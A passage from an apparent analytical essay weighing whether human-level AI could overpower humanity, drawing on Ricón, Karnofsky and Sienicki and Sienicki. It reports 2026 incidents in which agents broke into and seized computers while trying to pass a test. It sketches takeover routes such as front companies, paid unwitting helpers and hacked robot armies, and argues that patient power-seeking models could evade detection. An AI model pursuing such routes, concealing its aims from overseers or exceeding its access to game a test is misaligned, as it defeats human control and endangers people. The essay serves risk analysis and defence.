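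He sketches several ways a hostile system might try to get them. It could pay strangers online to do jobs whose purpose they don't know, or tamper with military equipment during manufacture. It could target the people a country's defence depends on. In the most developed scenario, it hides behind an ordinary-looking company whose staff have never met the founder, and the company develops robots until it no longer needs staff.

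Ricón also describes what could go wrong with that plan. Employees might wonder how so few people got so much done, or tell their friends about their remarkable employer. Somebody would eventually notice a fully automated factory. He doubts that anyone can design great robots without trial and error and experts on site. A system limited to human ability would have more trouble carrying out the plan than Ricón's hypothetical system, which thinks 100 times as fast as a person and plans better.

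The need for human help also limits what a hostile system would want to do early on. Ricón argues that a deadly plague would be a poor first move because it would kill the people the system relied on. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* likewise observes that a system at this level would not survive long after killing everyone unless it could keep the power on and replace broken hard drives. A conflict with human-level systems would therefore be more likely to begin with threats, bribery or sabotage than with an attempt to kill everyone.

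This protection weakens as people automate more physical work. Shulman told Ricón that an arms race could put parts of the world's armed forces under AI control long before AGI arrives. Hacking a robot army may be much easier than persuading human soldiers.

### Warning signs

People might notice early takeover attempts and stop later ones. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares AI systems to rebels, who don't attack their government while it would be hopeless, but go quickly from peace to war once they see a chance to act together.

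History only partly supports him, since governments detect and defeat many rebellions. People also have advantages over AI systems that no government has over rebels. A developer can read much of what its agents write, run the same model thousands of times in a test, and retrain every copy after one misbehaves. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests that a system will probably think of taking over the world long before the attempt is worthwhile, which might give people time to discover what it is thinking.

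But the systems that reveal themselves will tend to be the careless ones. Suppose 100 models are disposed to seek more power, and 90 of them try to get it too early. Developers catch and retrain all 90 and might reasonably conclude that their methods work, but the other ten stay in service because they have better judgement. The breaches of 2026 were a useful warning about reckless agents, but correcting those agents doesn't show whether developers could detect patient ones.

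### The claim that human-level systems are already deadly

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* goes further than Karnofsky, guessing that a roughly human-level system could kill everyone before it became much more intelligent, if it could take over its servers and run many fast copies of itself. On this view, humanity would not recover from a single escape.

The essay compares such a system to a colony of "ems", human minds copied into computers. They would all have the same values, so they might coordinate extraordinarily well, and they could test changes to their own minds on spare copies. According to the essay, Yudkowsky believes that ems of human geniuses could very likely set off runaway self-improvement. The author thinks that even if they couldn't, many fast virtual laboratories working on nanotechnology could probably develop something that would end the world.

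So the essay brings back two of the powers that Ricón excluded. One commenter objected that the essay doesn't really assume human-level AI, because a system equal to all of humanity combined, with perfect coordination and a computer's speed, is a superintelligence. The commenter added that the first human-level system might run fifty times slower than a person, because somebody would probably pay to train one before it could run at a reasonable speed.

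The objection is good, but it doesn't remove the danger. A million fast copies could do things that no individual could, even if each were only as clever as a mill manager. But fast thinking does not speed up physical experiments. If a weapons project needs 50 days of thinking and 50 days of laboratory work, thinking 50 times as fast shortens it from 100 days to 51. Virtual laboratories would avoid this limit only if their simulations were accurate enough to replace experiments, and the essay gives no evidence that they would be.

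Human history offers little guidance on this claim. Commenters on the essay could think of few, if any, capable, charismatic and methodical people who had patiently tried to destroy all of humanity. Many people have tried to wipe out a particular group. One commenter found it reassuring that few of them succeeded, but another replied that some did.

### From serious harm to permanent catastrophe

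Karnofsky moves quickly from AI systems that outnumber us to the defeat of the whole world. Sienicki and Sienicki usefully separate the claim that a mechanism is harmful from the claim that it would lead to permanent catastrophe, and require separate evidence for each. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence.

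Extinction and irreversible collapse each require more than a terrible disaster. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on electricity and global trade, so anyone who claims a disaster would cause extinction has to explain what would happen to the survivors. Anyone who claims it would cause irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, since failing to recover for 50 years would not prove that recovery was impossible.

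Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation and E any of the three permanent outcomes. If Q is the chance of avoiding all three after a catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of recovering from it (Q) is 95%, and there is a 1% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe. The total risk of permanent ruin is then 0.5% + 1%, or 1.5%. If Q is 50%, the total rises to 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own. But two people could agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still differ fourfold on the risk of permanent ruin because they disagree about recovery.

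The 2026 incidents provide direct evidence for coordination among copies and for the seizure of computers, at least briefly. They provide some evidence about ability, because the agents carried out skilled break-ins. They don't support the premise of a shared aim opposed to humanity, because the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. They have almost no bearing on Q, because no society had to recover from anything.

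Sienicki and Sienicki respond to the objection that only a superintelligence could be so dangerous. They argue that narrower systems can also do serious harm if organisations use them widely or give them important roles. But they concede that this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe. That remains the largest gap in Karnofsky's argument about human-level systems.

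Measuring the intermediate steps would narrow the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki propose estimating how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to respond, and how often they then stop it. A developer could test this regularly by having a hidden team stage the behaviour. The results might not carry over to more capable systems, but they would be better evidence than a single breach.

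### Making society harder to overpower

Most research on AI safety tries to improve the systems themselves. Ricón argues in Nintil that people should also make society more resilient, because preparation can change the odds in a conflict with AI. He recommends better cybersecurity, better protection against biological attack, and more coordination among the owners of computers large enough to run an AGI. As a first step, he suggests running detailed war games of AI takeovers. He doubts that anyone will ever prove a particular AI system safe, and considers work on society's defences at least as promising.

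Ivan Vendrov, one of his reviewers, found this very unlikely. He thought making society significantly more resilient would cost far more than making AI systems safer, and compared it to dealing with self-driving cars by building taller barriers along the motorway, or with nuclear war by building bunkers.

Suppose a developer could prevent a certain kind of attack by spending €100 million on its model, while protecting a thousand mills would cost €1 million each, or €1 billion in total. Vendrov would be right by a factor of ten, provided every dangerous system came from that developer. If a criminal used another model, or removed the safety training from a stolen copy, only the mills' own defences would work.

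The cost of resilience also depends on how much computing hardware people have to secure. If Ricón is right that only large data centres can run the most capable systems, securing a few hundred buildings would provide much of the protection needed. If his reviewers are right about compression and distributed computing, people would have to secure far more machines, which would strengthen Vendrov's objection.

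Ricón conceded that, other things being equal, making one system safe takes less work than adapting the world to an unsafe one. He still wanted both, because of bad actors and the distribution of power. If an AGI with its own aims could easily take over the world, an obedient AGI could do the same for its creator, and making it more obedient would not help anyone else. Secure data centres and soldiers who can refuse an order would hinder either kind of takeover.
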